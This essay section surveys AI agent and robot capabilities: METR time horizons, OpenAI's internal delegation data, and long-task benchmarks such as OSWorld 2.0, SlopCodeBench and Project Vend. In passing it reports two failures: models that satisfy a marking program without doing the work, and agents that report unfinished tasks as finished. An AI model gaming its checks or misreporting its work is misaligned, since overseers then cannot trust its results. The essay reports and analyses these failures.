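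### Missing data, missing touch or a missing model of the world?

Direct evidence supports the data explanation. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20% of their robot data, the robot model π0.7 got much worse at new tasks, whereas removing a random 20% did less harm. The model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) was trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movement and beat the previous best result on a test of simulated household tasks by 10.8 percentage points, with the biggest gain on unfamiliar combinations of tasks.

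More data clearly helps, but 100,000 hours is about as long as an 18-year-old has been awake, at 16 hours a day. The Xiaomi model succeeded 57.4% of the time on that test. An 18-year-old has spent only part of those hours handling things, so a shortage of hours alone cannot explain why the robots do worse. As with text, the robots seem to learn less from each hour than a person does. Recording more hours is also slow, because a robot can't practise in thousands of identical kitchens at once.

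Researchers can test the hardware explanation by having a skilled person control the same robot. If the person succeeds where the model fails, the hardware is good enough and the software is at fault. *RoboDojo* (2026) does this with three kinds of real robot and operators who each have more than 1,500 hours of experience. In the T-shirt test, the people and the model did about equally well, so better software alone might have helped little on that first attempt. With NEO, by contrast, 1X uses human operators because they can do chores with the robot's hands that its software can't yet do reliably.

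NEO's hands are also a good test of Brooks's view. *这个机器人的手，有点灵活过头了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that each hand has 25 independent movements, including the wrist, compared with 27 for a human hand, and that its skin measures pressure and detects when an object starts to slip. In 1X's video, the hands tighten a light bulb and pick a grape. Hardware has been a serious limit. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers tough and strong enough for industry. But a hand that can detect a grape slipping still needs software that can respond correctly, and almost all existing robot data was recorded without touch. Better hands may make the data shortage worse for a while, because developers will have to collect new demonstrations.

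The third explanation, which LeCun holds, is that robots lack a learned model of the physical world that predicts what will happen if they push, tilt or let go of an object. In January 2026 he said that none of the companies building humanoids had any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful, and he argues that the methods that worked for language do not work for robotics. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids, also rejects the idea that more training data is the answer.

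Part of π0.7's success supports LeCun. Its VLA runs alongside what its makers call a lightweight world model, an image generator that draws what the scene should look like a few seconds later. These pictures made π0.7 better at folding laundry with the unfamiliar arm. They were critical when it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge after training only on the opposite. But the generator draws the intended result and doesn't predict what would happen if the robot squeezed harder. The robot needs that prediction when a glass starts to slip.

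Other developers are building robots around such predictions. Runway, a company known for generating video, introduced a model in October that turns what it learned from video into robot commands. The model learns mostly from footage filmed from the outside (Le Fil Robotique, *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique*, 2026), so Brooks's objection about touch applies to it in full. Early results for the approach are mixed at best. In *X2Real*, DreamZero, which also builds on video prediction, often began tasks sensibly but completed only 4.85% of them even under familiar conditions, getting about a third of the way through on average.

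## How long a task can an AI agent finish alone?

Agents that work only on a computer have improved much faster than robots. Patel forecast that they would still fail at week-long projects in 2026 and 2027. Testing that forecast requires measuring how long a task is and how often an agent completes it. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley. On its tests, the leading models could handle tasks of about one hour in March 2025 and of up to 27 hours in November 2026. But in OpenAI's published figures on the work its own researchers give to agents, the agents still fail to finish more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help.

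### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The length is the time a skilled person needs. A model is typically several times faster when it succeeds, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours. The measure first appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

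1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a program that marks the result.
2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.
3. It runs a model on every task six times, with tools and a limit on time and output. Reviewers check suspicious runs, because a model can sometimes satisfy the marking program without doing the work.
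4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. It reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The people in step 2 have about five years of relevant experience on average but have never seen the project before, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would be quicker. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people usually try each task. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the version they studied, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's figure instead.

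The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve:

log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. The number α is higher for a more capable model, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the length, each doubling of the task's length divides the odds by the same factor.

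### What a model can do 99% of the time

GPT-5 is a good worked example, although OpenAI released it in August 2025 and has long since surpassed it. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports from METR's evaluation that its horizon was 137 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the curve relating success rate to task length, which gives the horizon at other success rates.

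- **From 50% to 80%:** the odds go from 1 to 4, and the task gets 137/25 = 5.48 times shorter. So making a task 5.48 times shorter quadruples the odds.
- **At 90%:** the odds are 9, which is 4^1.585. The task has to be 5.48^1.585 = 14.8 times shorter than 137 minutes, or about 9 minutes.
- **At 99%:** the odds are 99, which is 4^3.315. The task has to be 5.48^3.315 = 281 times shorter, or about half a minute.

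If the curve still holds at 99% reliability, a model that could do a two-hour job half the time would reach 99% only on jobs that take a person 30 seconds or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take people two minutes. GPT-5's success rate may therefore barely improve as tasks shorten from 30 minutes to two, and its horizon at 90% success may be less than nine minutes. Their finding also means that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

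A 50% horizon reflects average performance, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks fell into each group could get far more out of the model than the average suggests.

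The same figures bear on LeCun's argument that a model's errors accumulate as its output grows longer. If GPT-5 had run the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 50% success rate at 137 minutes would imply 80% at 44 minutes. The fitted curve instead falls to 80% at 25 minutes. Success fell more gradually with length than a steady build-up of errors would predict, with more failures on short tasks and fewer on very long ones. Large differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length would produce this pattern. Errors can still accumulate, but length alone is a poor guide to whether a model will fail.

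### METR's November 2026 update

By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 software tasks in the set took people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably, so the tasks could do little to distinguish it from a better model. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

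Longer tasks are expensive to make. Having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours of specialist work, which *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates would easily cost more than a million dollars.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November, reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, but remained weaker on tasks that call for judgment.

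The pace has picked up. METR originally found a doubling time of seven months, with signs that it had shortened to about four months in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds an acceleration on three measures of progress, but notes that all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both subjects, and the companies have deliberately trained their models for them.

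A 27-hour horizon at 50% is a poor guide to how long a task one could safely leave to the model. One can estimate that length by assuming that GPT-5's slope also applies to the newest models. The assumption is reasonable, because Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope shared by all models predicts results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each. But they used the older set of tasks, and their finding may not hold for the new ones.

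| Success rate | GPT-5 (August 2025) | A model with a 27-hour horizon (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | About 5 hours, if the slope is the same |
| 90% | About 9 minutes, from the curve | About 1.8 hours, if the slope is the same |
| 99% | About half a minute, from the curve | About 6 minutes, if the slope is the same |

This greatly weakens the critics' claim. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, and anyone who said in 2025 that agents would still lose track of the task after an hour or two of programming was wrong. For self-contained software work with a checkable answer, the claim no longer holds for tasks of up to several hours, and it now concerns reliability on longer ones.

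Patel's forecast about week-long projects may also turn out to be wrong. If a working week is 40 hours and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon will pass a week in about two months and the 80% horizon in about eleven, both before the end of 2027. But he was forecasting complicated projects on a computer, which are rarely as neat as METR's tasks.

On unusually well-specified tasks, agents may already have passed a week. Cotra, who works at METR, mentions a C compiler, a web browser and the conversion of a large video game, which would each take one person weeks or months. Agents did them imperfectly, but well enough that Cotra judged in March that their horizon on such work was above 100 hours. Cotra also guessed that the horizon on METR's usual kind of task would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, after forecasting 24 hours in January. The measured 27 hours is much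 closer to the January forecast, but METR changed the tasks in between, so the comparison doesn't show which guess was better.

### Are very long tasks just bundles of short ones?

METR's long tasks are supposed to be single pieces of work, such as debugging a complicated system where each fix reveals another bug. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

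Cotra doubts that many tasks stay indivisible as they get longer. Several people couldn't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, and a month-long project usually benefits from a written design and a division of labour. If most large projects are collections of shorter jobs, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size. Some would manage and divide up the work, and the others would do the pieces and keep careful records.

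Cotra expects this to work for many software projects but probably not completely. People do better work when they understand what the whole project is for, and dividing six months of work into pieces that can be done without that understanding might take two months. This is one reason to be careful about extrapolating from 27 hours to a year. The horizon could also stop being a useful measure well before it reaches a year, because the best measure of a large project may be how long a whole team needs, which one of Cotra's colleagues has proposed using.

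### How far can the human times be wrong?

Every time horizon is calculated from how long people took, and people differ widely. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis in late November to include uncertainty about the human times, which METR treats as exact. This made the confidence intervals for the models' horizons 14% wider. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The newest result, 27 hours, would become 12 or 62 hours.

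METR also leaves out the times of people who failed. This omission makes tasks look shorter than they are, which understates the models' horizons. If two of four people finish a task in six hours and the other two give up after ten, the average includes only the first two. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time is much more dependable, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's times are all twice as long as they should be, horizons of one, two and four hours are really half an hour, one hour and two hours, but they still double at the same rate. The doubling time could still be biased if METR had stronger people do the harder tasks, because those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the models' progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler has asked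 METR for the data needed to check this.

Other changes to the method have had modest effects. In its January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks and different testing software. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, although those intervals were wide. Nguyen and Fithian criticise how METR turns results into horizons, but they do not dispute that the growth has been exponential.

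None of these checks can show that the tasks resemble ordinary work, which matters because the chart is hugely influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, Zhengdong Wang, who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". METR warns against reading the chart as a forecast about jobs. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

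### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

A company that uses agents all day can see how they perform on real work rather than tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents finished, without help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

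The 46% depends on two judgments about each task: whether the agent finished it and how long a person would have needed. A wrong time estimate puts the task in the wrong group. If people would need only half the estimated time, for example, the 46% would describe tasks of one to two hours. METR's benchmark has an advantage here because people were timed doing most of its tasks.

The trend from March to October is harder to interpret than either figure because researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as the agents improve. An example using OpenAI's two success rates shows how much this can matter. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and serving code.

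- **Half of each:** the overall success rate is 0.5 × 79% + 0.5 × 25% = 52%.
- **Four-fifths monitoring:** it is 0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 25% = 68%.
- **Four-fifths serving code:** it is 0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% = 36%.

The agents are equally good in all three cases. The success rate will rise if researchers learn what agents do well and delegate more of it. It will fall if they delegate harder tasks, and the published trend will then understate the agents' progress. Researchers at OpenAI have probably done both since March. A doubling in seven months is too large to dismiss as a change in habits, but it isn't a precise measure of how much the models improved.

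An agent that fails half the time can still be useful. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which suggests that a researcher can afford to give an agent a task, check the result and discard it if it's bad.

### Naam's case against the benchmark figures

The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's figures with what benchmarks would predict. METR hasn't tested every model, so Naam used estimates that convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, into METR's time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models. For similar data published by Google, the ratio was 41. The ratios for *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid progress toward superhuman AI, were even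 higher, at 111 and 114.

Naam also compares the internal horizons with benchmark results. The best models on 1 September had an estimated benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80%, which Naam gives as 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. That puts OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes and, by the same calculation, Google's at about nine.

Naam estimated from benchmarks that September's models could finish 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. In November, METR found that the best public models finish tasks of about that length, 27 hours, only half the time. Much of the 133-fold gap therefore comes from a fault in the conversion from ECI scores, not from METR's tests. With GPT-5's slope, METR's result implies about five hours at 80% success, still roughly 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

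Naam responds to the objection that ECI may not be the ideal measure. This is a fair complaint about the largest ratios, but the gap of about 25 remains. Naam also considers whether Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could be true, and Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data. But the ratio of 33 compares benchmark estimates with real work for the same models, so one company's lead over the others can't explain it.

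The remaining objection, about impossible tasks, is the most serious. A researcher may delegate something that nobody could do as described, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If 15% of delegated tasks were like this, an agent would have to finish 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were, no agent could reach 80%, however short the tasks were. Impossible tasks matter much less at a 50% success rate, and the gap is indeed smaller there. An agent that finishes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks probably has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Twelvefold is a better guess than 33-fold at how much the benchmark overstates what the models can do, though OpenAI's agents and METR's public models may have been different.

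Some of that remaining gap may come from how the tasks are timed. METR times newcomers to a project, and it accepts that its figures probably overstate how long an expert needs. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know their own code, the same work would count as shorter at OpenAI than at METR. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 gives some idea of how large differences between people can be, and it is far below twelve. The rest of the gap is probably real. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test. Naam makes the related point that a test with automatic marking favours clear-cut tasks from the start.

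Naam is less convincing about the rate of progress. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. But on two-to-four-hour tasks, the odds of success rose from 0.30 in March to 0.85 in October. Assuming GPT-5's slope, that is equivalent to the horizon growing 3.6-fold in seven months, or doubling every 3.8 months, which is close to METR's rate. The two findings are compatible if agents are improving at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones, though a change in what researchers delegate could also explain either finding.

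Epoch AI, the research organisation behind ECI, ran a smaller test on its own work in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff really do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores. A model can fall short of this demanding standard and still save people a lot of time. But it is the relevant standard for Patel's forecast, because a person who hands over a week-long project expects usable work back.

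## What goes wrong when agents work for a long time in real settings?

In METR's tests, the best agents can finish a 27-hour programming task about half the time, but OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the much shorter tasks that the company's researchers gave them. Today's agents can usually do each step of an office task, such as finding a receipt or filling in a form, so researchers have looked for what goes wrong over the course of a whole task.

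### LeCun's argument about accumulating errors

LeCun offered an explanation at a debate at New York University in March 2023, where he showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He argued that a model that writes one token at a time has some chance of going wrong at each token, so over a long answer it will almost certainly go wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is p^t.

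- **99% success per step:** 0.99^100 = 37% over 100 steps.
- **99.9% success per step:** 0.999^100 = 90% over 100 steps.

Solving for t gives the number of steps that a model can complete at a success rate s:

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. A model that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance at about 693 steps, though it would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues point out that LeCun's formula therefore also supports the opposite conclusion, that small gains in accuracy can produce very large gains in the length of task a model can do.

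The formula assumes that the chance of an error stays the same and that nobody repairs a mistake. The second assumption is plainly wrong for people. Programmers often write code that fails on the first run, then read the error message and fix it. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes in time. Then only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it repairs only half of them, the chance is 61%.

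LeCun's argument still applies to mistakes that an agent doesn't notice or can't undo, though it doesn't show that long tasks are impossible. A coding agent can check its work by running its program after every change, but an expense form will usually accept a wrong amount, and an email to the wrong customer can't be unsent.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested the assumption that the chance of an error stays the same. They gave each model a list of five-letter words paired with numbers from −99 to 99. The model then received one word at a time, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first word. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th word without a mistake.

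The models got worse as they went on, either because the history was getting longer or because it contained their earlier mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of wrong totals. When the record had no errors, models with more than 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect at the 100th word. The more errors it contained, the worse even these models did. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes includes more mistakes.

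Models that reason before answering don't seem to have this problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed accurate at the 100th word even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding rather than for continuing a pattern, and the model's earlier reasoning was removed from the record, so it started fresh on each word.

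Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and get the total right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Assuming a constant error rate, GPT-5 made an uncorrected error in about one of every 10,000 steps. When the steps are simple and the plan is fixed, errors accumulate far too slowly to support LeCun's conclusion. But an agent at work also has to choose the steps, and it can choose the wrong ones.

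### Lost instructions and unchecked results

A long task also fills the context window. In tests by Froger and colleagues, agents did worse when a very large window held most of their history. Compaction makes room by summarizing that history, but the summary can leave out a condition that the user set at the start.

Summaries don't always cause trouble. GPT-6 Astra used compaction in its near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize, its run with only its own notes scored lower and cost more, about $26,000 compared with $19,000, although that run used a higher reasoning setting. But an office task, unlike one of these games, may have a dozen small conditions, and a summary could drop any of them.

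*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests agents on 108 long computer workflows in real desktop software and working copies of email, banking and chat services. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on an updated version of the original test.

In one of the new tasks, the agent submits an expense claim. It has to follow a written guide, take the right amounts from a messy set of receipts, compare them with bank records and find an employee's details in an old report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the agent should do. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask. Each task has about 27 checks on average, and the agent completes a task only if it passes them all.

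In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, completing 20.6% of the tasks at about $72 each. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%, so it earned about 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete. Longer tasks were much harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but neither completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

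The agents failed mostly because they forgot conditions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check the result. They rarely failed because they couldn't click the right button or write the code. They did worst when they had to work out something they hadn't been told directly, or keep track of many items as the situation changed. One agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. It failed because it didn't act on a number it already had, not because a small slip grew over hundreds of steps.

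None of the models in *OSWorld 2.0* spent more than 7% of its activity on recovering from and repairing mistakes. The agents failed most of their tasks, so the figure wasn't low because they made few mistakes. LeCun's arithmetic describes this kind of work better than it describes programming, because the agents caught too few of their errors.

An agent that skips the final check may also report a task as finished when it isn't. If four out of five workflows contain a mistake and the agent doesn't report which ones, a person has to check all of them. For many jobs, that checking would use up most of the time saved.

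### SlopCodeBench and the cost of early choices

Some problems aren't mistakes at the time. A programmer can write something that works perfectly today and makes next month's change much harder. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measured this with 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages, for a total of 196. In one problem the agent builds a tool for searching code:

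1. The tool finds exact text and simple patterns in Python files.
2. It also handles JavaScript and C++.
3. It searches by the structure of the code, not only its text.
4. It can apply more selective rules and fix what it finds.
5. It also handles Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that builds its tool around Python in the first stage will have to rewrite much of that tool in the second stage and again in the fifth. At each stage, the agent gets the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the conversation in which it wrote that code. It never sees the tests. Under the strictest rule, the program must pass every test from the current stage and all earlier ones.

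GPT-5.5 did best in the paper, passing 14.8% of stages, or 29 out of 196. No agent passed every stage of any problem, but the low pass rates on individual stages already made that likely. Even without the tests from earlier stages, GPT-5.5 passed only 28.1% of stages, and a problem has more than five stages on average. If the stages were independent, its chance of passing five in a row would be 0.281^5, or about 0.2%. The tests are also strict, because an agent that overlooks one unusual case can fail that stage and all the later ones. On tests of the main features alone, GPT-5.5 passed 66.8% of stages.

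The code itself gives better evidence of decline. Orlanski and colleagues measured how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions, which they call erosion. They gave each function a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 40 paths and 100 lines has a weight of 40 × √100 = 400. Ten functions with 4 paths and 16 lines each have a combined weight of 10 × 4 × √16 = 160. A program made up of these eleven functions has an erosion of 400/560, or 71%.

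The agents' code had an average erosion of 68%, compared with 34% for 473 open-source Python projects by human programmers. Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' attempts and in 53% of the human projects. Redundant or duplicated code made up 44% of the agents' lines and 19% of the human ones. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The model had written almost the same code for each of seven options instead of one function to handle them all. Orlanski's *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* criticises agents for copying and patching code when they should reorganise it.

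The human programmers were working on different projects from the agents, which weakens the comparison. Hobby projects with few followers had about the same erosion as the major ones, so the difference doesn't seem to come from popular projects having unusually tidy code. The finding that erosion grew five times as fast in the agents' code is less convincing, because it compares a stage, which adds a whole feature, with a change to a human project, which may be much smaller.

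It is also unclear how much the untidy code hurt the agents. From the first stage to the last, the share of programs that passed the main-feature tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the cost of a stage more than doubled, but this may be because later stages are harder. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 which bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If untidy code were the main reason for failure, tidier code should have helped, though the benefits might appear only in projects with more than eight stages. Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw, a test in which agents build on their own code over 98 milestones. Pass rates there fell from 80% to 38%.

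Newer models have barely improved on the strictest measure. On the current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra leads, passing 32 stages (16.3%), three more than GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 passes 13.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol does best when only the new tests count, at 32.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 does best on the main features, at 74.0%. Redundant code makes up 16% of GPT-6 Astra's lines, compared with 32% of GPT-5.5's, but GPT-6 Astra's erosion is slightly higher, at 56%. The slow progress could mean that models have hardly improved at planning for future changes, or that some hidden tests check details that the instructions don't make clear enough, which would hold back even a very good programmer.

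### Professional projects

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks collected from more than 250 experts in 55 fields. The tasks are based on projects the experts had already completed, often over days or weeks. Agents must produce the same kind of result, such as a financial workbook, a circuit-board layout or a 3D model, and programs mark most of the work against the expert's version. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the 38 hardest tasks.

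Agents seem to fail mainly because they misunderstand the task or take the wrong approach, rather than because errors accumulate. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 by cause and found that these two problems accounted for about three-quarters of them. The agents often lacked specialist knowledge, and wrote a quick script where a professional would have used the standard software. Only 3.8% of all runs reached the five-hour limit, so more time would not have helped much.

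*APEX-Agents* (2026) tests agents on 480 long tasks in investment banking, consulting and law. The tasks take place in 33 simulated workplaces, with the files and software that a person would use. The best agent passed 24.0% of the tasks in January 2026.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork. *Work Agents* (2026) explains that human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. This standard is harder in one respect, because a client can reject work for faults that no automatic test covers. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, met the standard on 2.5% of projects. That figure is more than a year old and is weak evidence about current agents.

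### Running a shop

A mistake in running a business can keep doing damage because there is no final step at which someone marks the work. In *Vending-Bench* (February 2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision was easy, but a full run could exceed 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed. A model might misread a delivery date or forget an order, then go off on a tangent from which it rarely recovered.

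These breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so running out of memory doesn't explain them. One false belief about the state of the business was enough to cause one if the model never went back to check it.

Anthropic tried the same thing with a real shop in its San Francisco office. *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month and lost money. The model told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and let staff talk it into discounts. In a second phase, reported in December 2025, newer Claude models did much better and the shop mostly stopped losing money. They also had better tools and stricter procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, so the improvement wasn't due to the models alone. Staff could still persuade them to consider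 some very bad deals.

### The search by 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a result that seems hard to reconcile with all this. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. If every agent worked the whole time, they worked about 20,000 hours in total, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person.

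People disagree about how much of this the agents did on their own. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does.

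Even if the agents needed very little guidance, a search like this avoids the problem that LeCun described, because one success can be enough, whereas one unrepaired mistake can ruin a chain of steps. If 950 agents worked independently and each had only a 0.5% chance of finding something new, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.995^950, or about 99%. Hundreds of agents could have wasted the whole 21 hours without affecting the result, as long as somebody could recognise the good result among the bad ones.

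The search is therefore strong evidence that large numbers of unreliable agents can do valuable work, particularly if people gave them little help. It is much weaker evidence that one agent can run a week-long office project, where a wrong decision on Monday affects everything that follows.

### Which failures have shrunk?

Scores on most of these tests have risen quickly, with SlopCodeBench as the exception.

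| Test | Earlier result | Newer result |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks completed in full | 20.6% (Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026) | 44.3% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026 model) |
| APEX-Agents | 24.0% (best agent, January 2026) | 43.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026 model) |
| Agents' Last Exam, version 1.1 | 30.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol, summer 2026 model) | 47.5% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 model) |
| SlopCodeBench, strictest rule | 14.8% (GPT-5.5, spring 2026 model) | 16.3% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 model) |

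The newer OSWorld figure comes from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, and the APEX figure comes from Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. The GPT-5.6 Sol result is from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, and the GPT-6.2 Astra result is from the company's SlopCodeBench page. Version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam has 122 public tasks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 24.0% on the original set.

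The tendency to repeat earlier mistakes has shrunk the most, and in Sinha and colleagues' test it disappeared when the models reasoned. Agents have also become better at carrying out long workflows. Claude Opus 5 completed more than twice as many OSWorld tasks as Opus 4.8 had about a month earlier, and on the tasks it didn't complete it earned about 60% of the credit, up from 43%. Partial credit may be rising more slowly now. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists the later Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 72.6%, compared with 70.6% for Opus 5. But Snorkel AI reports 77.7% for Opus 5, so differences of a few points may depend on the setup.

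Agents still fail more than half of the tasks in each of these tests because they lose track of conditions, misunderstand specialist work and leave results unchecked. There is little sign yet that they have become better at designing things they will later have to change. The critics' claim about long real-world tasks therefore holds in a weaker form. Agents can repair their errors, so errors don't inevitably multiply, but agents often fail to notice that anything needs repair.

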